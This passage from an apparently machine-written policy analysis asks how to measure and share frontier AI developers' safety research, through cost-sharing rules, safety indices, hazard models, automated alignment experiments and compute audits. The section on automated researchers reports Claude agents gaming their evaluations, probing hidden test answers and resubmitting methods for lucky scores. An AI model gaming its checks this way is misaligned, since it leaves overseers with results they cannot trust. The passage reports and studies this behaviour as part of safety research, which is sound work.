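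Under **benefit received**, whoever uses a good should pay for it, which favours companies that gain little from safety research. In the first example, each developer gained 0.5 from a unit of research, so the rule would have required equal shares. When gains differ, somebody has to estimate them, and each company has a reason to understate its own. Revenue is only a rough substitute, since a company with few customers may still depend on the public's trust in AI. The public would also gain a great deal from avoiding a catastrophe, so under this rule taxpayers should probably pay much of the cost.

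The climate literature also separates rules that create a duty from rules that create a right. *Multiscale Orientation Values* notes that principles such as responsibility and capability usually give a country a duty to help, while equality and sovereignty usually give it a right to use a certain amount of a resource. Safety research is a duty, but a limit on capability research would give developers rights. A government that halved the 1,380 units of non-safety R&D could let each developer keep half of its own, leaving 470, 180 and 40. This rule, called grandfathering, preserves A's lead. If the government instead gave each developer 230 units, A would lose three quarters of its non-safety research, and C could not use its full share because it has only 100 units of R&D compute.

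*30.000 ways to reach 55% decarbonization of the European electricity sector* (2021) shows a similar effect when it divides one carbon budget among European countries under several rules, including grandfathering and ability to pay. Under most of the rules, some countries leave part of their allowance unused because cutting emissions is cheaper for them, so total emissions fall by more than the target. An equal limit on capability research could likewise slow development more than the government intended, unless developers could trade their allowances.

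If developers from many countries joined, the rule would also have to account for differences between those countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes basing obligations on a country's level of development, technological capacity and governance. The proposal is modeled on the UN climate convention and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries, and is meant to help countries that bear the cost of complying with AI rules without much say in them. A Chinese developer with advanced models would be a difficult case, because its compute and its country's level of development could imply different obligations.

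### Combining the measures into one grade

Averaging the rankings does not settle the disagreement between the measures, because the result depends on which measures are included. In the table of three developers, C ranks third, first, first and second on the four measures. Its average rank of 1.75 puts it ahead of A at 2 and B at 2.25. But published compute overlaps with total safety compute, and leaving it out puts A first at 1.67, ahead of C at 2 and B at 2.33.

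The Future of Life Institute produces a much larger composite, the AI Safety Index. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, using an absolute standard rather than comparing the companies with each other. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

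| Developer | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Existential safety grade | Safety papers since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | 40 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | 0 |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.87 | F | 4 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | 0 |

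No company scored above a C+, although Anthropic was only 0.04 short of a B−. Anthropic's first place is fairly secure because it led five of the six domains. OpenAI led the other, risk assessment, and could come first only if that domain were weighted heavily.

The index measures how responsibly a company behaves, and contributions to shared research are a small part of that. Only two of the 37 indicators, published safety research and support for outside researchers, deal directly with those contributions. Both belong to the existential safety domain, which has four indicators. If the experts weighed those four equally, the two made up a twelfth of the overall grade, so a company could double its safety publications and barely change its score.

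The table shows that Google DeepMind published 12 more safety papers than OpenAI but has a lower grade for existential safety, where the experts also considered each company's strategy and its monitoring of its own models. Alibaba published four papers, but its grade is no higher than that of Z.ai, which published none. A company can also earn credit in information sharing by publishing the standing instructions it gives its models, signing voluntary codes or answering the institute's survey. These may be good practices, but they give other developers few new safety methods.

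Averaging also lets a good grade in one domain make up for a bad one in another. A geometric average (the sixth root of the product of the six grades) lowers the scores of developers with uneven grades much more. With the published letter grades, Anthropic would score about 2.4 and OpenAI about 2.1, and the order of the top three would not change. Meta would score zero because of its F for existential safety, the same as Mistral, which has five Fs. The order in the middle can also change with the method. Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba in the institute's scores, but a simple average of their letter grades puts Alibaba ahead, at 0.68 to 0.57.

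Composite ratings of countries show a similar pattern. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) reports that changing the weights or the averaging method matters for a few countries, mostly in the middle of the ranking. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, quotes a warning by Saltelli, a specialist in such ratings, that untested composites can be "constructed to tell any story". When it recalculated its own ranking with a geometric average, countries moved by a mean of 1.13 places. The top two and bottom two countries did not move under any set of weights it tried. Weights can matter more, however. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) found a significant difference between an established ranking of countries' AI development and its own rankings without fixed weights.

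*Ratings and rankings* (2011) describes a fuller test, in which analysts vary the weights, the averaging method, the treatment of missing data and the choice of indicators, and see how much the ranking changes. Outsiders can run only part of this test on the AI Safety Index. They can reweight the six domains, but the experts used their own weights and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of OpenAI's D+ for existential safety came from its research.

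Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh since the previous edition. In the new edition, the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the current harms domain, where xAI received an F. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey. Its conduct may well have worsened, but some of the fall could come from the new indicators.

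The ranking also depends on who the judges are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. The index lists Mistral's open models as a form of access for outside researchers, but the company still received an F in that domain. A measure of contribution could publish a separate score for such access, so that readers who value it more than the experts do could rank the companies themselves.

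## Whether more compute and money produce more safety

Ranking developers by safety compute or safety share assumes that more safety research makes AI safer. That is probably true in general, but a fair ranking also depends on how much safer. If doubling safety compute doubled the protection, a developer with a 10 percent safety share would contribute twice as much as an equally large one with 5 percent. If a few ideas or people account for most of the protection, the two might contribute about the same. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so the evidence consists of economic models and some experiments on small parts of the problem.

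### A model of safety learning

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the "takeoff period" between an AI that automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts in every field. In the model, the developer's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the developer uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

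Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1. Its pace depends on the square root of the compute in capability research, and better models also speed up the research that produces the next ones. Meanwhile the developer builds up a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, which grows each month by

0.086 × *y*(*s*), where *y*(*s*) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*s*/0.05)^0.5

and *s* is the share of all compute that goes to safety research. Half of the learning at a 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, since a developer also learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

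The hazard, meaning the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI, is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model of capability *F* in use, and it adds up month by month. *k*(*F*) is the danger of training a stronger model, and it depends on how much capability the developer adds. Safety knowledge scales both down and protects every later model. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−*H*).

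The learning formula gives a developer much less than proportional credit for extra compute:

| Safety share of all compute | Speed of learning | Months to halve the hazard of a given model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Raising the share from 5 to 25 percent multiplies the compute by 5 but speeds up learning only 1.62 times. After a year at a 5 percent share, safety knowledge has cut the hazard of a given model to 36 percent of its unprotected level, compared with 19 percent after a year at a 25 percent share. Five times the compute therefore roughly halves the remaining hazard.

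### What a 25 percent share achieves in the model

Gan then imposed different safety shares on three developers that race each other because the first to finish is more likely to win the market. The last column gives the risk if they instead agree on one pace that suits them all:

| Safety share | Capability research when racing | Risk of catastrophe when racing | Risk when all slow together |
|---|---|---|---|
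| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the model, devoting 25 percent of compute to safety would cut the risk to about 46 percent if developers kept capability research at half of their compute. The risk falls only to 53.6 percent because they respond to the added safety by speeding up capability research. The model probably exaggerates this response. In the 25 percent case, safety and capability research use all the compute, leaving none for customers, which no company would accept. The modelled developers accept it because their payoff depends on how the race ends and excludes revenue along the way.

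In these results, pace affects the risk more than the safety share does. When the developers slow together, raising the share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk by only 1.7 percentage points, because slowing has already removed most of it. But at a 5 percent safety share, the coordinated developers almost stop capability research, giving it 0.06 percent of their compute, and take 69 months instead of 18. If they could delay by no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent, which is lower than with a fivefold increase in the safety share and no coordination.

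All of these numbers describe an illustrative scenario. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by AI Futures Project, which also puts the risk at 40 percent if outside assessors limit it. Gan treated the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and chose the 0.086 in the learning formula to match. The 5 percent starting share, the square root, and the end of the danger with the takeoff period are all assumptions. If the risk at full speed starts at 25 percent, the racing developers stay at 25 percent and the coordinated ones reach 3.8 percent.

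The productivity of safety research, which the 0.086 represents, affects the results at least as much as the share of compute spent on safety. At double the productivity and a 5 percent safety share, the racing developers' risk falls to 44 percent, below the risk at a 25 percent share. A developer would have to put 45 percent of its compute into safety to learn that fast at ordinary productivity. At three quarters of ordinary productivity, the race speeds up and the risk rises to 89 percent.

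If safety research is too unproductive, even devoting all compute to it may not be enough. In a third paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a government that caps the monthly hazard near AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent and allows at most a year of delay. Without protection, the final model's hazard is about 57 times the cap, so safety knowledge has to halve it 5.8 times. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months the deadline leaves. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumed, even using every chip for it cannot meet both the cap and the deadline. Dario Amodei has argued that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but says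 it does not give a regulator a number to rely on.

### Who should give up the compute

A developer that wants more safety compute has to take it from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan's companion paper, compares these options by how much each reduces hazard for a given loss of customer services. Taking chips from customers reduces their service immediately but delays no model. Taking chips from capability research delays better models, which customers also want, but gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before dangerous models arrive.

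The paper compares taking compute for safety research from capability research with taking it from customers, for a single developer with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 14.8 percent in safety and 35.2 percent serving customers. Moving one percentage point from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days, and removes 25 percent more hazard than taking the point from customers. How much customers lose from the delay depends on what happens to the research chips after the takeoff. If the chips can all serve customers, the delay postpones a large gain, and customers lose 68 percent more than if they had supplied the point directly. Taking compute from customers then removes more hazard for the same loss to them. If the chips cannot serve customers, perhaps because they were built for training, customers lose 6 percent less from the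 delay, and capability research is the better source. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff.

Other conditions can reverse the answer. If capability research already takes more than 64 percent of compute, taking the compute for safety from it should be better than taking it from customers in every case, because trimming a large programme slows it less. The same should hold when a lot of compute is moved to safety, since customers with little compute left lose more from each further cut. But if safety research is very unproductive, slowing capability research mainly prolongs the danger from models already in use, and it is better to take the compute from customers.

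Anthropic's accounts suggest that capability research should be profitable for the company. At least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and the company says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. The 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

Taking safety compute mainly from customers cuts the modelled risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the lower scenario. This result depends on spending early, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger and chips are worth less to customers while models are weaker. The plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and cuts the share in steps to 5 percent by about 15 months into the takeoff. With a constant 14.8 percent share, customers lose the same amount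 in total, but the risk is 57.7 percent. An auditor who sampled one week near the end would therefore rank a developer that spent early well below one with a constant share, although the first had done more to reduce the risk.

The source of the added compute also affects safety's share of R&D compute, the kind of figure Anthropic published. If a developer with the full-speed shares moves 10 points of its compute to safety, that share rises from 9 to 23 percent when the compute comes from serving customers and to 27 percent when it comes from capability research, though safety researchers get the same amount either way.

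### AI agents that do safety research

Experiments with AI agents give some direct evidence of what compute can achieve, because the agents can use it to do research without waiting for people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People may one day face a similar problem when supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

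Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute and model use. That is less than 0.01% of the estimated $250 million or so that Anthropic spent on safety compute in 2025.

The result did not carry over well to new data or to a production model. When the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new data, one worked for both mathematics and coding, and the other failed on coding. When they tried one of the leading ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspected that they had not applied the idea well, but they also noted that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with. The agents also cheated, and some worked out the correct answers to test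 questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which teams of five Claude agents worked on ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one by training a small model for about half an hour on one GPU. The evaluators kept one set of test questions hidden and rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

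On the hidden questions, the agents' best methods beat the untrained model for all ten faults, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts.

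The study used only about 800 GPU-hours to train 1,601 methods for half an hour each, which comes to roughly $2,400 at $3 an hour. The agents cost another $4 an hour each to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. None of these became a reported result.

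Chen and colleagues also asked a Claude model to fix an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. By comparison, two published training programmes for other models used about 300,000 and more than 1.4 million human or artificial comparisons between answers.

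This is the closest thing to a public example of a large safety effort achieving little more than a small one, but the comparison is imperfect. The audit covered only the ten faults that the agent was trying to fix, whereas Anthropic's training had to deal with everything else as well. Still, the full programme outperformed 60 hours of automated work by only 7 points on those faults, a far smaller gap than the difference in compute or training data would suggest. In the experiments on small models, larger training sets did not raise scores either.

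Sharing results may have mattered more than some of the inputs. In a test on flattery, the agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap to a perfect score when they could read each other's findings and 17.1 percent when they could not. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it supports crediting developers for publishing their results as well as for compute.

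### When more research gives false confidence

Both experiments had a score for the agents to improve. Much safety research has no such score, because nobody can safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that in such cases more automated research could make people more confident in a wrong safety assessment.

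The argument starts from tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents also share training data and methods, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. People make such errors too, but other sciences usually correct them through repeated experiments. In alignment, the correction might come only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

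Suppose a developer runs five tests on a new model, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all five miss it because they rely on the same false assumption, the chance of missing the flaw is at least 5 percent. A hundred more tests based on that assumption would not bring that chance below 5 percent, though they would raise the developer's safety spending and its count of safety papers.

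Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They say their results may not extend to work that people find hard to judge, and that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or very rare. Anthropic called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" in its summary of the same research. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the important work is hard to judge. The experiments so far cannot settle this because they used only problems whose solutions could be scored.

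According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Part of that improvement may come from general ability rather than safety research, so it does not measure what the safety budgets achieved.

### Compute, people or ideas

Safety researchers disagree about what holds them back. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that researchers should look for safety methods that improve as compute grows. One example is debate between AI assistants, where a longer and deeper debate should give people more confidence in the answer. AI Futures Project says some research programmes need large amounts of compute, either for experiments beforehand or for monitoring while a model runs.

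Other evidence suggests that a shortage of people limits safety research. MATS, a training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, and that AI automation is making this worse by raising the standard for new recruits. The supply of juniors is large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. At five juniors to a supervisor, these graduates would need 400 to 500 senior researchers. Money can pay for more fellowships within months, but it takes years to train someone who can run a research team.

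The agents may relieve part of the shortage. Wen and colleagues say that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, and that automation would free people to work on vaguer problems. They expect the main constraint to become the design of good tests. Two later results are consistent with that. Chen and colleagues found that agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied the creation of benchmarks, found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen's agents already had benchmarks to aim at. Human judgement seems to matter more when the task is to decide what to measure.

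*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI's abilities. Some forecasters rely on that assumption when they expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, a developer that saves its safety compute for that period may get less alignment research from it than planned.

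Even where compute is scarce, adding more speeds up only part of the work. A ten-week project might spend six weeks running experiments and four on senior researchers' judgement. With ten times the chips, the experiments would take 0.6 weeks and the whole project 4.6, about half the original time. The share of time spent on experiments will change as problems change. Chen and colleagues used half-hour training runs, but they expect harder faults to appear only when agents work for days, and studying those will take many long and expensive runs.

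### When a safety share is a fair proxy

A safety share works best for comparing developers that do similar, compute-intensive research at the same stage of development, or for following one developer whose mix of research stays about the same. Differences between low shares deserve more attention than equal differences between high ones. In Gan's formula, raising the share from 1 to 5 percent speeds up learning by 38 percent, while raising it from 21 to 25 percent speeds it up by about 6 percent.

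Whether the share or the amount of compute matters is harder to settle. Gan's formula uses only the share, so a developer that doubles its chips and keeps its share learns no faster. Take the three invented developers from the previous section, and treat their R&D compute as all they have:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Safety share | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| Learning speed if the share matters | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.50 |
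| Learning speed if the amount matters (50 units = 1) | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

C learns fastest under Gan's assumption and slowest if the same square-root rule applies to the amount of compute instead. The amount seems the more natural choice for research that other developers will use, because C could not run an experiment that needs 40 units of compute at any reasonable share. Gan lists the missing effect of total compute as one of the model's limits.

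A safety share is a poor proxy when some developers work with few chips, like the proof team described earlier, or find cheaper methods. It also leaves out pace, which in Gan's results has a larger effect than any safety share developers adopt while racing. Two developers with safety shares of 10 percent can impose very different risks if one is building more capable models twice as fast.

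## Telling safety research from capability research, and checking the figures

A developer's safety share also depends on which of its work counts as safety research. Much of a frontier developer's work makes models both safer and more capable, and the developer usually decides how to classify it. To split costs by safety share, developers need a definition that rivals would apply in the same way and auditors who can check that they did.

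Anthropic made a promise in November 2026 that depends on the same distinction. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. As reported, the wait covers only capability research, so somebody has to decide whether each project counts as that. For example, the new model might help build a tool that finds sabotage in AI-written code. The same tool would also find ordinary bugs, and the company could use it to train its next model to write better code.

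### Why the two kinds of research overlap

Training a model with human feedback to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, and is probably the most familiar case of overlap. Oversight research can also serve both purposes. A developer that wants to check its AI agents' work needs a reliable automatic judge, and can then reward the next model for work that the judge rates highly. Capability research can also make a model safer. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer harmful answers by accident, though it may also be more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

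Because of this overlap, a better score on a safety test may not come from safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely such tests track general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models. That score captured 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. Finally, they ranked the models on each safety test and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and 0 percent means they are unrelated.

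Two of the tests were common measures of alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades a chatbot's answers to 80 questions, each with follow-ups. In Chatbot Arena, people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer.

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

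The mean correlation between the capability tests was 67.5 percent, and the researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low. By that standard, the two alignment tests behave much like tests of capability. A company could train a larger model and report its higher scores on these tests as progress on alignment, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They found that many other safety tests also correlated highly with capability, and said it was hard to predict which tests would not.

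The correlations do not prove that capability produced the better scores, because companies that can afford large training runs can also afford more alignment training, which would give the same pattern. Defenders of alignment research also argue that alignment is about whether people can direct a model towards the goals they choose, whatever its abilities, and that this matters most in unusual situations, where a model might skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues reply that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment tests do not capture them. If they are right, a developer cannot use a high score on these tests as evidence that it has solved the problem its alignment research addresses.

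The models in the study are now old, but the blog Windows on Theory reported that alignment has risen in newer, more capable models, which fits the same pattern.

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety test's correlation with capability. An assessor could go further and credit a developer only for improvement that capability does not predict. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of capability is associated with 3 more points on a safety test. A developer releases a model with 4 more points of capability and 15 more points on the safety test. Capability predicts 12 of the 15, so the developer gets credit for 3. This adjustment would improve an outcome measure, but a safety share requires classifying each project while it is still under way and has no results.

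### A definition built for pacing

Westover and Sheffield defined "capabilities activities" for a limit on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They wanted the definition to meet three requirements. First, substantially cutting the compute used for these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should still be true if companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

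Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield give two reasons for a narrower definition. Companies could use their remaining compute to improve safety, and access for outsiders would spread power and information about what the models can do. Their definition therefore exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", though they suggest removing one or both exemptions if it proves too hard to apply. Without the safety exemption, safety research would count against the same chip-hour limit as capability research.

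In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability than miss work that speeds up AI. Anthropic similarly counted mixed research as capability compute. Dean and Larsen also define capability compute broadly, as compute with any positive effect on capability, even if the work also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of this. But they describe the remaining research as having "minimal" effects on capability, which allows for a small effect. They concede that a precise definition is difficult, and say that the exact boundary matters little if companies cannot use the exempt compute to make large capability gains.

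The difference between "any" and "minimal" matters for borderline projects such as these:

| Project | Effect on safety | Effect on capability | Probable class under the broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on human feedback | It follows instructions more reliably | It becomes a better product | Capability |
| Building an automatic judge of AI-written code | The judge can detect sabotage | The judge can help train better coding models | Capability |
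| Removing texts on biological weapons from training data | The model is less useful to attackers | Probably little, but data filtering is among Dean and Larsen's examples of capability work | Unclear |
| Testing whether a model can hack | The developer learns of a danger | The results may show what the model should practise | Unclear |
| Examining a finished model for signs of deception | The developer may find a hidden fault | Probably very little | Safety |

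Counting doubtful work as capability research makes sense if the aim is to slow development, because the main danger is a loophole. In a cost-sharing agreement, a mistake in either direction gives a developer the wrong amount of credit. Under that rule, a company would get no credit for the code judge, even though it may be the most useful thing the company gives its rivals that year. A measure of contribution could use the same records but put mixed work in a separate category. A company with 4 percent of its compute in narrow safety research and 6 percent in mixed research would then report a safety share of 4 to 10 percent, and the developers could agree on how much credit mixed work deserves.

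The think tank IFP proposes specifying which automated AI R&D activities are likely to pose severe risks, and giving companies incentives to move resources elsewhere once those activities cross a threshold. Regulators would not have to decide whether a project was safety research, but the rule would not show what share of a developer's research is safety research.

### Compute disclosure step by step

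Dean and Larsen's procedure for compute disclosure begins with a log of every job on the company's chips. For a research job, the log includes the time, code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any other jobs or agents that the job started. An auditor could use these links to trace work launched by AI agents back to a person. For a customer's request, the log notes whether the company later trains on it, in which case the compute counts towards capability. The log also includes the text, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it, and then the company has to classify the work without a transcript.

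The company then converts hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. The conversion ratio can change the safety share. Suppose safety researchers use 100 hours on older chips while everyone else uses 300 hours on new ones. If a new chip counts as three old ones, safety's share is 100 of 1,000 units, or 10 percent. If it counts as four, the share is 100 of 1,300, or 7.7 percent. Both ratios could be reasonable, because a chip may be three times as fast at one kind of job and four times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios so that readers can redo the calculation.

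Next, AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. Small sorting mistakes can distort the safety share because capability research is so much larger. If 2 percent of the capability R&D at Dean and Larsen's example company is misclassified, other R&D appears to take 5.3 percent of compute instead of 4, and almost a quarter of that 5.3 percent is capability research. Misclassifying 2 percent of other R&D as capability research moves less than 0.1 percent of the company's compute.

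The company also estimates its idle compute, including spare chips, chips that are out of service and new racks not yet in use. The example company has 7 percent idle, more than it uses for other R&D. A 2-point error in the idle estimate would misclassify compute equal to half of its other R&D.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish the results every two weeks, with an explanation of the method, an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Each disclosure would also describe about 30 non-capability projects. A random draw would pick them, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a fraction *p* of the compute in this category really went to capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects is such research is about 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰:

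| Capability research within the non-capability category | Chance that the sample includes some |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 99.9% |

The sample would therefore usually reveal a large error in a single disclosure, but it would measure the error only roughly. If 6 of the 30 projects were capability research, the true fraction could plausibly be between 8 and 39 percent. A year of disclosures would give a much better estimate, even though long projects would appear several times. All of this assumes that readers can recognise capability research from a short description, which would be difficult for something like the code judge.

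Developers should also face penalties for false disclosures. Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 law requires developers to publish, then move them to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They admit that executives might still lie, or that staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. But a chief executive and board who are accountable for the figures would probably want their own staff to check them carefully.

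### What an auditor has to establish

An outside auditor then verifies the disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see went where the company says it did, and that there is no other compute outside its view. An error in the first part usually means that work was misclassified, while an error in the second means that the total is wrong. Dean and Larsen note that misclassified capability work and compute outside the company can distort the figures even without explicit deception, so they recommend that each report include a specific denial of both.

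How closely the auditor should look depends on how much the parties trust each other. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* considers an agreement that might include China and the United States. Its author expects that checking only overall figures, such as the split of compute between training and inference, would not be enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those jobs are capability research.

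Inspecting the largest jobs first covers a lot of compute with few inspections, which suits a limit on capability research. It may work less well for measuring safety research, because much of that research could consist of small experiments that inspectors would rarely reach. Dean and Larsen's random sample would include some of these experiments, in proportion to the compute they use.

Outsiders also need enough information to believe the auditor. In November 2026, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's capabilities were improving, for which Anthropic had given it extensive access. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics complained that the study lacked rigour, and blames this partly on how much Anthropic had redacted from the public version. The sceptics included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who may not be impartial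 about a rival, but a cost-sharing agreement has to convince rivals. An auditor that can publish only a few percentages might fail to persuade them, even if it can see every entry in the log.

### A 6 percent error and a 4 percent share

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under strong pressure to misreport. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure.

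Their summary of this estimate does not say what the 6 percent is a percentage of. Their disclosures divide up all of a company's compute, so the most likely meaning is 6 percentage points of the total. For the example company, the possible meanings give very different errors:

| The error is 6 percent of | Error, in points of total compute | Compared with other R&D (4 points) |
|---|---|---|
| All compute (100) | 6.0 | One and a half times as large |
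| R&D compute (68) | 4.1 | About the same |
| Capability compute, including customer requests used for training (66) | 4.0 | The same |
| Other R&D itself (4) | 0.2 | Much smaller |

An auditor could confirm a safety share this small only under the last interpretation. That interpretation is unlikely, because Dean and Larsen designed the audit to limit capability compute and would have little reason to measure the error against the smallest category. If the error is 6 points of total compute, the auditor could not rule out that a company reporting 4 percent did no safety research. Anthropic's figure is similar, because 6 percent of its R&D compute would be about 4 percent of its total compute if R&D took 68 percent, as in the example.

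The same error would matter much less for a limit on capability research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping the capability share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. With an error of 6 points, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That would weaken the cap, but 21 percent is still less than a third of the 66 percent in the example without pacing.

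The error also limits which developers an auditor can rank. Suppose all undetected errors overstate safety research, by up to 6 points. A developer that reports 10 percent then has a true share between 4 and 10 percent, and one that reports 5 percent has a true share between 0 and 5, so the auditor could not be sure which did more. To be sure, it would need a gap of more than 6 points between the reported shares, or more than 12 if the errors could go either way. Most differences between developers may well be smaller than that. A high minimum share is easier to check than a ranking, since a company that reports 25 percent must be spending at least 19 percent.

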